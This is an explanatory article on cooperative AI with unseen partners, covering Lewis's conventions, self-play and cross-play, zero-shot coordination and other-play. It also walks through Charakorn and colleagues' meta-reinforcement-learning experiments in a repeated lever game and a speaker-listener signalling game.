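# Cooperating with unseen partners: tests of social compliance and language interpretation for cooperative AI

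## Partners an agent never trained with

Cooperative AI research studies systems that pursue a goal together with people or other machines. These systems usually learn by practising with a fixed set of partners, and many then do badly with anyone else. Their habits fit those of their training partners, and the signals they respond to may mean something different, or nothing, outside the training group. An *unseen partner* is any partner, human or artificial, that the agent did not meet in training, and researchers use small cooperative tasks to measure how well an agent works with one. In a test of *social compliance*, the agent has to fit its actions to habits that a partner or group already follows, and in a test of *language interpretation*, it has to work out what a partner's words or signals mean. Both names come from *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*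 (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2021), which tried one learning method on both kinds of test.

### Conventions

Two drivers approach each other on an unmarked road, and each has to keep left or keep right. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same side and pass safely, and 0 otherwise. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note, presents this as the basic game in the theory of convention. Both keeping left and both keeping right are *Nash equilibria*, combinations of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone, and the two are equally good.

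A newcomer arrives in a town that settled long ago on which side of the road to drive. If she picks a side by tossing a coin, she matches the locals half the time and earns 0.5 on average. If she always keeps right, she also averages 0.5 across towns, half of which drive on the left. She can raise that average only by learning about the town, not by steering better.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of such cases in 1969. He defined a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his five conditions. Everyone conforms to the regularity, expects the others to conform, and has roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes as everyone else. Everyone also wants general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform. Finally, there is an incompatible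 regularity that people would want everyone to follow on the same terms, which makes the convention arbitrary. A newcomer lacks the common knowledge that Lewis also required, in which everyone knows that these conditions hold, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Critics have attacked nearly every part of Lewis's definition of convention, and two of their objections matter for machines. Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing of any alternative, like an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one. The same is true of an artificial agent trained only with drivers who keep to the right. Margaret Gilbert argued that conventions carry an "ought", which Lewis's account in terms of preferences and expectations does not capture. The simplest tests of social compliance also lack this "ought", since an agent that breaks the local habit loses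 reward but nobody reproaches it. AI researchers mostly use a thinner notion, in which a convention is whichever of several possible solutions a group of partners happens to have converged on. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) takes this notion from Lewis.

### Learning with a partner

Most of the agents in these tests are trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error, acting, receiving a numerical reward and adjusting itself to collect more of it. An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action, or into probabilities over actions. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish. In a fully cooperative task, all agents receive the same *shared* reward, so none can gain at another's expense.

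If the partner comes from a population $\mathcal{P}$, the quantity to maximise is the expected return

$$J(\pi,\mathcal{P})=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mathcal{P}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}r_t\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $p$ is a partner drawn at random from the population, and $r_t$ is the reward the two earn together at step $t$. $H$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. On the road, with a single meeting and a population split evenly between left and right, every policy scores 0.5. Suppose instead that the same two drivers meet ten times, the partner never changes sides, and all meetings count equally. A policy that guesses once and then copies the partner's choice of side earns 9.5 on average.

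A policy that always drives on the right would earn all 10 points with a right-hand driver and none with a left-hand one. The missing half point is lost while the agent finds out which side its partner drives on. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) makes the same observation about any *best response* to a population, its term for a policy that maximises this kind of average.

### Self-play and cross-play

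In *self-play*, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself or with a partner that trains alongside it. The method needs no outside partners and has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. Those games are zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, explain that self-play is safe in two-player zero-sum games because, if it converges, it converges to an equilibrium, and every equilibrium strategy secures the best result that a player can guarantee against any opponent. Strategies from separate equilibria are therefore interchangeable, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, citing a result by John Nash. An unfamiliar human opponent poses no special danger either, because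 a person who plays such a game suboptimally only increases the machine's score, according to *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019).

None of this holds for driving. If one driver comes from the right-hand equilibrium and the other from the left-hand equilibrium, the pair earns 0. Lerer and Peysakhovich call conventions *incompatible* when such a mixture is no longer an equilibrium. They warn that cars could learn in a simulator to avoid one another perfectly and then drive on the wrong side in the society they enter. Agents they trained in a small traffic game did split into two such camps.

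Mixed teams of people and self-play-like agents have, however, done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* suggests that the agents' individual skill may explain those results more than any coordination with people. Training a whole group of agents together does not reliably help either. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) describes how a common payoff encourages the agents to play alike, which leaves them little more varied than agents from self-play.

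*Cross-play* exposes the problem by pairing agents from separate training runs. Suppose that two runs of the driving game end in different conventions:

| | Partner from run 1 (right) | Partner from run 2 (left) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent from run 1 (right)** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent from run 2 (left)** | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) give the usual summary, which is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells. Here the averages are 1 and 0, so the gap is 1. Over many runs that split evenly between the sides, average cross-play would approach 0.5. Treutlein and colleagues accordingly expect robots that learned separately to swerve left or right to crash into each other half the time.

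Two runs are far too few for a real test. If both had settled on the right, all four cells would contain a 1 and the agents would seem able to cooperate with anyone, but they would still fail in a town that keeps to the left. More runs help account for chance differences in training, but if the training method itself favours the right, adding runs won't show how the agents would do on the left.

### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

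*Ad hoc teamwork* is the problem of building a single agent that can join unfamiliar teammates who share its goal. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) illustrates it with strangers in a foreign park who rush to help an injured cyclist. Nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and some of them have no language in common. The paper also specifies a test. The evaluator draws a capable team from a pool of possible teammates and replaces one random member with the candidate agent, without modifying the others. After repeating this with many teams, the evaluator compares candidates by their total scores. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions behind the problem: no coordination beforehand, no control over the teammates, and a common objective. The agent and its teammates may still adapt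 during the task.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) defines *zero-shot coordination* in the strict sense as a problem for designers. Suppose several firms build self-driving cars that will meet in traffic, and must choose a learning algorithm for them. The firms can agree on the algorithm but not on the strategies it produces, the cars get no data about one another's behaviour, and each pair meets once. Every partner therefore comes from someone who was trying to solve the same problem, whereas an ad hoc teammate may be any agent in the pool.

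This can change which action is best. Suppose the two drivers have a third option, slowing to a crawl, which gives a score of 0.9 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. Self-play aimed at the highest score will not settle on crawling, because agreeing on either side of the road scores more. An ad hoc agent that faces a pool of self-play drivers, half of them on each side, should therefore pick a side and score 0.5 on average, since crawling would score 0. The firms should prefer an algorithm that leads to crawling. Left and right are mirror images, so the firms cannot choose between them by reasoning alone, but there is only one way to crawl, and all their cars will score 0.9. Treutlein and colleagues draw the same contrast with a game of ten levers. Other-play, the algorithm that Hu and colleagues propose, finds such options by shuffling equivalent actions between the partners during training,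 so that neither can rely on an arbitrary choice.

Treutlein and colleagues also found a flaw in the formal version of the problem. Several incompatible strategies can tie for best under other-play, so an optimal algorithm needs an arbitrary rule for breaking ties. Designers would have to agree on that rule in advance, which zero-shot coordination was meant to rule out. The researchers suggested letting designers share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run).

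A faithful test would have independent teams write the algorithm from scratch, but researchers nearly always run one program with several seeds. Wolski and colleagues checked this shortcut by building 22 versions of an other-play program. They discarded the 11 that played poorly even with their own training partners and compared the rest in a cooperative game called Yokai. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points in cross-play and agents from different versions 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This result supports the shortcut for one algorithm in one game. However, a single team chose all the variations, and separate teams might interpret a specification in ways that changing code settings would not reproduce.

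Many authors use "zero-shot coordination" more loosely, to mean a first meeting with any unseen partner. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* applies the term to human partners, who have not agreed on an algorithm with anyone. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. The meaning of a good zero-shot score can therefore depend on who the partners were.

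### Who plays the stranger

A *scripted partner* follows hand-written rules, such as "always keep left". It takes almost no compute to run. The experimenter knows which convention it follows and how it differs from the training partners, so a failure is easy to trace. However, it does only what its programmer thought of.

A *learned partner* gets its behaviour from training, usually reinforcement learning. This takes computing time. In Yokai, a single run took Wolski and colleagues up to nine hours on one graphics processor, and they trained 176 policies. The experimenter also doesn't choose which conventions the partners learn. Sriraman and colleagues note that training can produce some conventions much more often than others, and that people may prefer different ones. They group the trained partners into conventions by their cross-play scores and give each convention equal weight, though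 equal weights may not match human preferences either.

They also object that most collections of learned partners contain only agents committed to one convention, so an agent that trains with them learns to follow and never to lead. In their example of a professional kitchen, some cooks could switch to a better division of work if a newcomer started it, and others could not.

A *human proxy* is a model trained to imitate recorded human play. The recordings have to be paid for only once, and the proxy can then play any number of episodes and be used to test every agent. Hu and colleagues observe that if designers could predict people accurately, coordinating with them would reduce to learning a best response to the prediction. Such accuracy is hard to achieve because the recordings cover only situations that the recorded players got into, and an unfamiliar agent may well lead the proxy into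 others.

People are the most expensive partners and the hardest to control. In the human study in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), participants recruited online played three four-minute rounds in a session of about half an hour, for $7 and a bonus of up to $3. At that rate, a hundred participants cost $700 to $1,000 before any platform fees and provide 20 hours of play. The experimenters had to slow the agents down to human speed. An experimenter also can't be sure that a person assigned a convention will follow it for the whole session. But people can report how much they trusted an agent and how hard it was to work with, and this study asked them to.

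### Why the tasks are so simple

Agents can fail with strangers for reasons unrelated to conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three possible causes of a gap between self-play and cross-play: poor training, situations with the stranger that the agent never practised, and incompatible conventions. The paper's Button Game shows how easily these can be confused. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can identify the animal without any agreement with her. Agents trained in self-play still failed with partners from other training runs, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

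Something similar happens in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In one layout, agents averaged 199 points in self-play and 138 in cross-play. When Gessler and colleagues started the training episodes from a wider range of situations, the averages were 200 and 193. In another layout, the same change cut the gap between self-play and cross-play from 104 points to 44, so unfamiliar situations explain much of the failure there, but perhaps not all of it.

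Choosing a side of the road removes most of this ambiguity. Any agent can keep left or right, and a single meeting presents no unfamiliar situation, so if the pair fails, the partner's choice is the reason. Shih and colleagues separate behaviour that depends on the rules of a task from behaviour that depends on convention. Every competent partner will find the action that works if there is only one, but if two work equally well, only experience with the particular partner can show which to choose. Success in the driving game depends entirely on convention. Repeated play brings back a little of the ambiguity, because two self-play agents that always match in training never practise what to do after a mismatch, so their first mismatch with a stranger is itself an unfamiliar situation.

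### Matching and interpreting

Signals can be conventions too, and Lewis devised a game for them. *Convention for One* describes the smallest version, in which a sender sees which of two states holds and gives one of two signals. A receiver, who cannot see the state, then chooses one of two acts. Both earn 1 if the act fits the state and 0 if it does not. Two codes work perfectly, each the reverse of the other. If the states are equally likely, a receiver who reads the signal by the wrong code does worse than one who ignores it, earning 0 instead of an average of 0.5.

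Formally, this is another coordination game with two good solutions, but a newcomer has to learn the convention differently. A driver who sees another car keep left can do the same, whereas copying a signal doesn't help, because it looks the same under either code. The receiver has to use the reward or the context to link the signal to what turned out to be true. With two signals and two meanings, one outcome is enough, because the other signal must have the other meaning. With five signals and five meanings, there are 120 possible codes. A correct guess about one signal still leaves 24, and a wrong guess rules out only one meaning for that signal.

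## Matching a partner's habit in the lever game

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul tested social compliance with a lever game. Two players each choose a lever without seeing the other's choice and earn a point if they choose the same one. The game is a repeated version of a one-shot puzzle that Hu and colleagues had used to explain zero-shot coordination. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) includes a variant in a set of nine coordination problems for agents built on language models.

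### One pull, ten levers

Suppose there are ten levers, and each pays 1 if both players pull it. Strangers can do no better than choose at random, which earns them 0.1 on average. Hu and colleagues then cut one lever's payoff to 0.9. That lever now has the same role that slowing to a crawl had for the self-driving cars, and two strangers who both pull it earn 0.9.

Self-play does not find this solution. In each training run, the agents settle on one of the nine better levers. Agents from two different runs choose the same lever only a ninth of the time, so they earn 0.11 together on average. When Hu and colleagues trained agents from 30 random seeds, self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners and failed with agents from other runs. Agents trained with other-play pulled the odd lever and earned 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

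Other-play changes what the agent tries to maximise. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected return $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$, whereas other-play looks for

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J\left(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\right)\right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of *symmetries* of the game, which are the relabellings of its states, actions and observations that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. The term $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after a random relabelling from this set. In the lever game, a symmetry can shuffle the nine equal levers in any of $9!=362{,}880$ ways, but it must leave the 0.9 lever in place because no other lever has the same payoff.

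In practice, the program draws a new shuffle for each agent at the start of every training episode. Both agents may have the habit of pulling "lever 4", but that label now points to different levers, and they match only by luck. If $q$ is the probability that a player pulls one of the nine equal levers, and both players use the same $q$, the expected score is

$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(q)=\frac{q^2}{9}+0.9\,(1-q)^2.$$

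Always pulling one of the nine ($q=1$) gives 0.11, always pulling the odd lever ($q=0$) gives 0.9, and every mixture of the two gives less than 0.9. By the same formula, the odd lever would remain the best choice under other-play even if it were worth only 0.12, because both players would be sure to agree on it.

Shuffling the labels for one player has the same effect as shuffling them independently for both. Hu and colleagues prove this from the fact that applying the same relabelling to both players changes nothing. A policy's other-play score therefore equals the score of two players who each break the symmetry at random and independently, like two designers who cannot consult each other. Treutlein and colleagues found ties between equally good strategies in other problems, but this game has no such tie because only one policy is best.

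The argument relies on two assumptions. The first is that the players share no labels for the levers. If the levers were numbered, two people might both choose lever 1. An option that stands out because of shared knowledge or presentation is called a *focal point*, and Hu and colleagues exclude focal points from the problem. The second assumption is that the algorithm is told what the symmetries are. This is trivial with ten levers, but Gessler and colleagues point out that no single set of symmetries holds for all of Overcooked, because the symmetries depend on the kitchen's layout. "Up" and "down" may be interchangeable in one layout but not in another.

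### Do people pull the odd lever?

Other-play is the right choice for a player whose partner also uses it. With other partners, whether to pull the odd lever depends on the probability $p$ that the partner pulls it too. The odd lever earns $0.9p$ on average and a random choice among the other nine earns $(1-p)/9$, so the odd lever is better when $p$ exceeds about 0.11. A partner who chooses among all ten levers at random pulls it with probability 0.1, just below that threshold.

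Experimental economists have given people almost the same problem. In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) showed 126 students at the University of Trento three circles on a screen, each with an amount of money written in it. The students were paired anonymously. If both clicked the same circle, each received the amount in it, and otherwise they received nothing. In one of the 18 games, the amounts were 10, 10 and 9 euros. Two players following other-play would choose the 9, because each would expect only 5 euros from guessing between the two 10s. Only 13.5% of the students chose it.

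An other-play agent would have done badly with these students. It would have chosen the 9 and earned about 1.20 euros on average, while choosing randomly between the two 10s would have earned about 4.30. The 9 is the better choice only if at least 36% of partners choose it.

The students did notice uniqueness when the unique option was also a better deal. When the odd circle paid 11 instead of 9, 96% chose it, though someone who ignored the partner would also have chosen it. Stronger evidence comes from a game in which one circle gave the first player 11 and the second player 9, another reversed these amounts, and the third gave each player 10. In this game 89% chose the equal split, even though each player could have hoped for 11. Faillo and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to see an option as a meeting point when both players would do better with either alternative.

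Earlier evidence is mixed. Faillo and colleagues describe two experiments by other researchers, in Amsterdam and Nottingham, which included games with four options worth 10 and one worth 9. Large majorities in Amsterdam chose the 9, while in Nottingham all five options were about equally popular. The Amsterdam participants had also played games in which one label was plainly the odd one out, which may have led them to think about uniqueness.

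*Level-k theory*, a leading account of how people reason in such games, predicts the failure. It starts from a naive player who chooses at random. The player one level up gives the best response to that, which is one of the 10s, and each higher player responds to the one below, so nobody above the bottom level chooses the 9. Hu and colleagues had tried building this kind of reasoning into their agents, hoping to make them less arbitrary, but they remark that in hindsight it was bound to fail in the lever game. Other-play agents played better with people than self-play agents did in the card game Hanabi, so the result with the three circles does not hold for every task.

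### A partner with a fixed order

When all the levers give the same reward, other-play has no odd lever to choose and scores no better than chance. Players can improve only by playing more than once and learning what their partner does. Charakorn and his co-authors built this repeated version of the game, with five equal levers, 50 steps per episode, and a reward of 1 each time the players match. A player can't reuse a lever until they have pulled all five, so an episode consists of ten rounds of five pulls.

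The scripted partner goes through the five levers in a fixed order and repeats that order every round, whatever the agent does. Of the $5!=120$ possible orders, the researchers used 60 as training partners and kept the other 60 for testing. No order is better than another, so each is a convention in the thin sense that AI researchers use.

Suppose that the partner's order is 2-4-3-5-1 and that the agent begins by trying the levers from left to right:

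| Round | Partner | Agent | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-4-3-5-1 | 1-2-3-4-5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2-4-3-5-1 | 2-1-3-5-4 | 3 |
| 3 to 10 | 2-4-3-5-1 | 2-4-3-5-1 | 40 |

The only point in the first round comes on the third pull, so lever 3 belongs in third place, and none of the other four levers belongs where the agent tried it. Nine orders are still possible. In the second round, lever 2 scores in first place and lever 5 in fourth. That leaves levers 1 and 4 for second and fifth place, and lever 1 has already failed in second, so the order must be 2-4-3-5-1. The agent could work this out before its last pull of the round, but it has only lever 4 left, so it misses that pull. It matches every pull after that and finishes with 44 points out of 50.

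An agent that knew the order from the start would score 50, and random play averages 10. The trained agent averaged 35.03 with 60 partners it had never played with. No fixed sequence of pulls could come close to that score with so many different partners, so the agent must have used what happened early in an episode to choose its later pulls.

However, a simple plan scores almost as well as the trained agent. A player could try 1-2-3-4-5 in the first round, 2-3-4-5-1 in the second, 3-4-5-1-2 in the third and 4-5-1-2-3 in the fourth, ignoring the results until all four rounds are over. By then, it has tried four of the five levers in every position. Wherever none of them scored, the fifth must be right. The four rounds of searching score 4 points on average and the remaining six score 30, for a total of 34. The trained agent scored about one point more. It had learned to adapt, but it either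 searched slowly or kept making mistakes after it had found the order. The search in the table took only two rounds, but a less lucky second guess would have made it longer.

### Learning to adapt within an episode

The agent learned to reason by elimination through *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent over many tasks, or here many partners, so that it learns to adapt within a single episode. Over thousands of episodes, training slowly changes the agent's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to its inputs. Within an episode, the weights stay the same and only the agent's memory of the current partner changes.

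The memory comes from a *recurrent neural network*, a network that passes a set of numbers from each step to the next. Its operation can be written as

$$h_t=f_\theta(h_{t-1},\,o_t,\,a_{t-1},\,r_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t).$$

The network has weights $\theta$. At step $t$, it combines its previous memory $h_{t-1}$ with the current observation $o_t$, the agent's last lever $a_{t-1}$, and the reward $r_{t-1}$ for pulling it. This produces a new memory $h_t$, from which the network computes a probability for each lever. The agent then draws its next lever $a_t$ from these probabilities.

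Training aims to make $J(\pi_\theta,\mathcal{P}_{\text{train}})$ as large as possible, where $J$ is the average return over a population of partners defined earlier and $\mathcal{P}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of training partners. It repeats the following steps:

1. The program draws a training partner at random and clears the agent's memory.
2. The agent and the partner play a whole episode of 50 steps, during which the agent updates its memory after every pull.
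3. After collecting such episodes, the program adjusts the weights so that choices which led to more reward than expected become more likely.

For the last step, the researchers used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in a single update. Without this limit, one large change could erase a useful behaviour that the agent had just learned.

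The objective counts the reward of the whole episode, so training can favour an early pull that gives up a point but reveals something about the partner. A pull that misses earns nothing, and exploration has no reward of its own, but what the agent learns can improve its later choices. Clearing the memory between episodes also matters, because the agent then has to work out again whom it is playing with.

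### What the agent needs to see

The researchers compared four versions of the network that differed only in their inputs. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agents Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2021), a two-page abstract published before the full paper, gives the scores for all four. It used an earlier form of the game, in which each partner repeated a pattern of three levers, such as 1-4-5, instead of an order of all five. Random play scored 10 and perfect knowledge 50 in this version too.

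| Network | Own previous lever as input | Previous reward as input | Average score with unseen partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | No | No | 6.97 |
| a-RNN | Yes | No | 7.82 |
| r-RNN | No | Yes | 23.64 |
| ar-RNN | Yes | Yes | 36.17 |

Each average covers ten unseen partners and five training runs. The reward makes the largest difference because it is the agent's only evidence about the partner. An agent that receives its last action but not the reward gets no information about the other player. An agent that receives only the reward is better off, but because it sampled its last lever from a set of probabilities, it can't infer which lever earned the point unless one was almost certain to be chosen. Charakorn and colleagues give a similar explanation, that with both inputs the network can connect each reward with the action that produced it.

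An agent that learns nothing about its partner can score below 10, the chance score, because training and test partners come from the same limited pool. An agent without reward information plays the same way with everyone. In the five-lever game, each lever is in each position in exactly 24 of the 120 possible orders, so a fixed choice of lever is right for 24 of the 120 partners, or 20%, which gives a score of 10.

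Now suppose that, by chance, 15 of those 24 partners are in the training set and 9 are in the test set. The agent learns to pull that lever at that point because the pull is rewarded 15 times in 60, or 25% of the time. With the test partners, the same pull is rewarded 9 times in 60, or 15%. The agent's gain from fitting the training half is offset by an equal loss in the test half. The earlier game had fewer training partners and only ten test partners, so the gain and loss balanced less exactly and chance played a larger part. The plain RNN's scores ranged from 3.21 to 17.00 across partners, as one would expect of an agent that plays much the same way with everyone. The ar-RNN's scores stayed between 31.61 and 41.69.

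### Longer games and a change of partner

The agent had trained only in 50-step episodes with a single partner. Charakorn and colleagues also ran it for 500 steps to see whether its behaviour would break down, and its performance stayed stable to the end. This was not guaranteed, because a recurrent network can drift in a longer run as its memory reaches states that never came up in training. However, once the agent had found the pattern, it only had to repeat it for the remaining steps.

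Replacing the partner every 50 steps is a harder test. The memory contains a pattern that used to work, and the agent has to detect that the rewards have stopped and start searching again, which it never had to do in training. It managed this but adapted more slowly to later partners than to the first. The researchers attribute the slowdown to training with only one partner per episode. If so, including changes of partner in the training episodes would be the obvious remedy.

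The partner in this experiment switched abruptly from one fixed pattern to another, and the rewards fell at once. If a partner changed its habits gradually or made occasional mistakes, a missed reward could mean either that the pattern had changed or that the partner had made a mistake. Giving up the old pattern after every miss would then lose more rewards.

### How many partners, and which ones

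In the earlier game, Charakorn and colleagues trained agents with 5, 10, 15 or 20 partners. The more partners an agent had trained with, the better it cooperated with new ones. The full paper varied the number again, using 15, 30, 45 and 60. With very few partners, an agent can succeed by learning to recognise each of them. If only one training partner starts with lever 2, scoring a point with that lever on the first pull reveals the rest of the order, and the agent can follow it from memory. This shortcut fails with a new partner who starts with lever 2 but continues differently. As the number of training partners grows, such shortcuts stop working even in training, and a search that would work with anyone becomes the better policy.

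Having many training partners does not by itself ensure this. In another experiment, the researchers took the training partners from only one part of the range of possible behaviour, so some lever sequences came up more often than in a random selection and others never came up. The agents' scores with unseen partners fell significantly, but their training scores were as high as before and so did not reveal the problem.

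*Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) shows the problem in a smaller game. Two players each choose one of ten levers, see each other's choice, and then choose again. The partner always pulls the same lever, so the agent can guarantee a point in the second round by copying it. An agent trained with five partners, each with a different lever, averaged 1.2 points in training. It guessed right one time in five in the first round and every time in the second. With ten test partners, one for each lever, it averaged 0.6 points. It guessed right one time in ten in the first round, and in the second it matched only the five partners whose levers had appeared in training.

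This agent could see which lever it needed to pull but did not pull it. It had learned a separate response for each of the five familiar levers instead of the general rule "pull what your partner pulled". With that rule, it would have averaged 1.1 in the test. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* proposes a remedy that borrows from other-play. Relabelling the levers leaves the game unchanged, so the program can shuffle a training partner's labels to make it stand in for many others. As with other-play, someone must know which relabellings leave the game unchanged.

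### What scripted partners and frequent rewards make easy

Because the partners were scripted, the researchers could list every partner that the rules allow and be sure that no test partner had also appeared in training. They could also add partners in equal steps, or leave out a chosen part of the range, without changing anything else about the game. The study also tested agents with learned partners in its signalling game.

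The partner follows its order whatever the agent does, so the agent can search without changing the order it is trying to learn. Two players who both adapted could keep missing each other, like two people in a corridor who repeatedly step aside in the same direction. A human partner might also lose patience, or change the order to help. The lever game leaves out these complications and measures how well an agent can identify a fixed habit in a partner that doesn't make mistakes or give up.

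The rewards also help because they are *dense*, arriving after every pull and not only at the end of a task. In the example above, the agent could tell from the points which positions were right. If it had learned only the total for each round, 1 and then 3, four orders would still have been possible after the second round: 5-1-3-2-4, 4-1-3-5-2, 2-5-3-1-4 and the true one, 2-4-3-5-1. If it had learned only the total for the whole episode, it could not have adapted before the game was over. Dense rewards also make training easier, since the algorithm can credit individual pulls instead of spreading one final score over 50 of them.

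## Decoding a partner's signals in the speaker–listener game

Charakorn and colleagues tested language interpretation with a game that has a speaker, a listener and five landmarks. At each step, one randomly chosen landmark carries a reward, and only the speaker sees which one. The speaker sends the listener one of five symbols, the listener picks a landmark, and the pair scores 1 point if the choice is right. An episode lasts 50 steps, as in the lever game, so a listener who guesses at random scores 10 on average.

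Each symbol is a row of five numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, and nothing about the row suggests a particular landmark. A scripted speaker follows a fixed, private code that pairs each symbol with exactly one landmark. Other speakers use different codes, so the listener has to learn a new code with each new speaker. The listener is the same kind of recurrent network as the agent in the lever game, and the researchers trained it in the same way.

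### Why the listener has to choose

The idea for the game came from a task in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017). A listener moves across a plane towards one of three coloured landmarks, and its reward depends on its distance from the right one. The listener can do tolerably well without the speaker by going to the middle of the landmarks, which is never very far from any of them. Agents trained with several standard algorithms learned to do this and ignore the speaker's messages.

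Charakorn and colleagues closed this loophole by making the listener pick a landmark, so it can't stand in the middle. Because the reward moves at random, a listener that ignores the symbols scores 10 points on average, whichever landmarks it picks. Any score well above 10 has to come from using the symbols.

The change also makes the task easier to learn. Lowe and colleagues noticed that standard algorithms could succeed when the listener only had to reproduce what the speaker had seen in a single step. In the longer task, a speaker that sent the right symbol still lost reward if the listener walked the wrong way, and the researchers suspected this inconsistent feedback was a main cause of the failures. The discrete game has no walking, so the code is the only difficulty left.

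### How quickly a listener could learn the code

Suppose that a speaker uses A for landmark 3, B for 5, C for 1, D for 4 and E for 2. The listener receives A, tries landmark 1 and misses. It then receives B, tries landmark 1 again and misses. When A comes back, it tries landmark 3 and scores. C comes next, and the listener scores with landmark 1. Then B returns. Landmarks 1 and 3 already belong to other symbols, so the listener tries 2 and misses, which leaves 4 or 5 for B. E scores with landmark 2 and D scores with landmark 4, so B must mean 5. The listener has learned the whole code in seven steps with three misses, and it can score on all 43 remaining steps.

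It was a little lucky. Suppose that a listener settles the symbols one at a time. The first symbol could mean any of five landmarks, and a listener that tries them in turn will miss between zero and four times before it finds the right one, or 2 times on average. The second symbol has four landmarks left and costs 1.5 misses, the third costs 1, the fourth 0.5 and the last nothing:

$$2+1.5+1+0.5+0=5.$$

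A careful listener should therefore score about 45 out of 50. This is a reference point rather than an exact optimum, because the symbols arrive mixed together in a real episode.

With unseen scripted partners, the trained agent averaged 34.94. It missed about 15 times in an episode, three times as often as the careful listener. Other simple listeners help to place this score:

| What the listener remembers | Expected score |
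|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| For each symbol, only the landmark that scored | about 33 |
| For each symbol, also the landmarks that missed | about 40 |
| All of this, and which landmarks belong to other symbols | about 45 |

The listener in the second row guesses at random until a guess works, then sticks to it. With unlimited time it would average four misses per symbol, but each symbol comes up only about ten times in an episode, so the average is about 3.5. The listener in the third row never repeats a mistake but works out each symbol separately, so it averages 2 misses per symbol.

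The trained agent did slightly better than the blind guesser and worse than the listener that remembers its misses. This does not mean it worked like either of them, since an agent that searched well but kept making mistakes after finding the code could have the same average.

An earlier version of the study, in which the scripted partner was always the speaker, gave a similar score of 34.4. Charakorn and colleagues also ran that agent for 2,000 steps, forty times the length of its training episodes, and its performance held steady. It could adapt when the speaker changed every 50 or every 500 steps, though more slowly than it had to the first speaker. A change of partner can be confusing because two codes chosen at random agree on one symbol in five on average, so the agent has to find out which part of what it has learned, if any, is still right.

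With scripted partners, the two games pose nearly the same puzzle, although they look quite different. In the lever game, the agent has to match five places in a round with five levers, and in the speaker–listener game it has to match five symbols with five landmarks. Both games have 120 possible answers, and every guess brings a reward or a miss. The agent's average scores, 35.03 and 34.94, are almost identical. Charakorn and colleagues call one skill social compliance and the other language interpretation, but these scores give little reason to treat them as separate skills.

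### Partners that made up their own codes

So far, every partner had followed a script written by a programmer. For a harder test, Charakorn and colleagues trained new partners with reinforcement learning. Each pair learned together, independently of the other pairs, and could settle on whatever lever order or code it found. The adaptive agent, which had trained only with scripted partners, then played with these learned ones.

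| Who played | Lever game | Speaker–listener game |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive agent with unseen scripted partners | 35.03 | 34.94 |
| Learned partners with their own training partners | 48.75 | 38.80 |
| Learned partners with partners from other pairs | 13.80 | 10.42 |
| Adaptive agent with learned partners | 32.62 | 25.63 |

The learned partners had clearly formed their own conventions, since each did well with the partner it trained with and badly with partners from other pairs. Their cross-play score of 10.42 in the speaker–listener game is about what random guessing would give. Their lever game score of 13.80 is somewhat higher, perhaps because some pairs learned similar orders.

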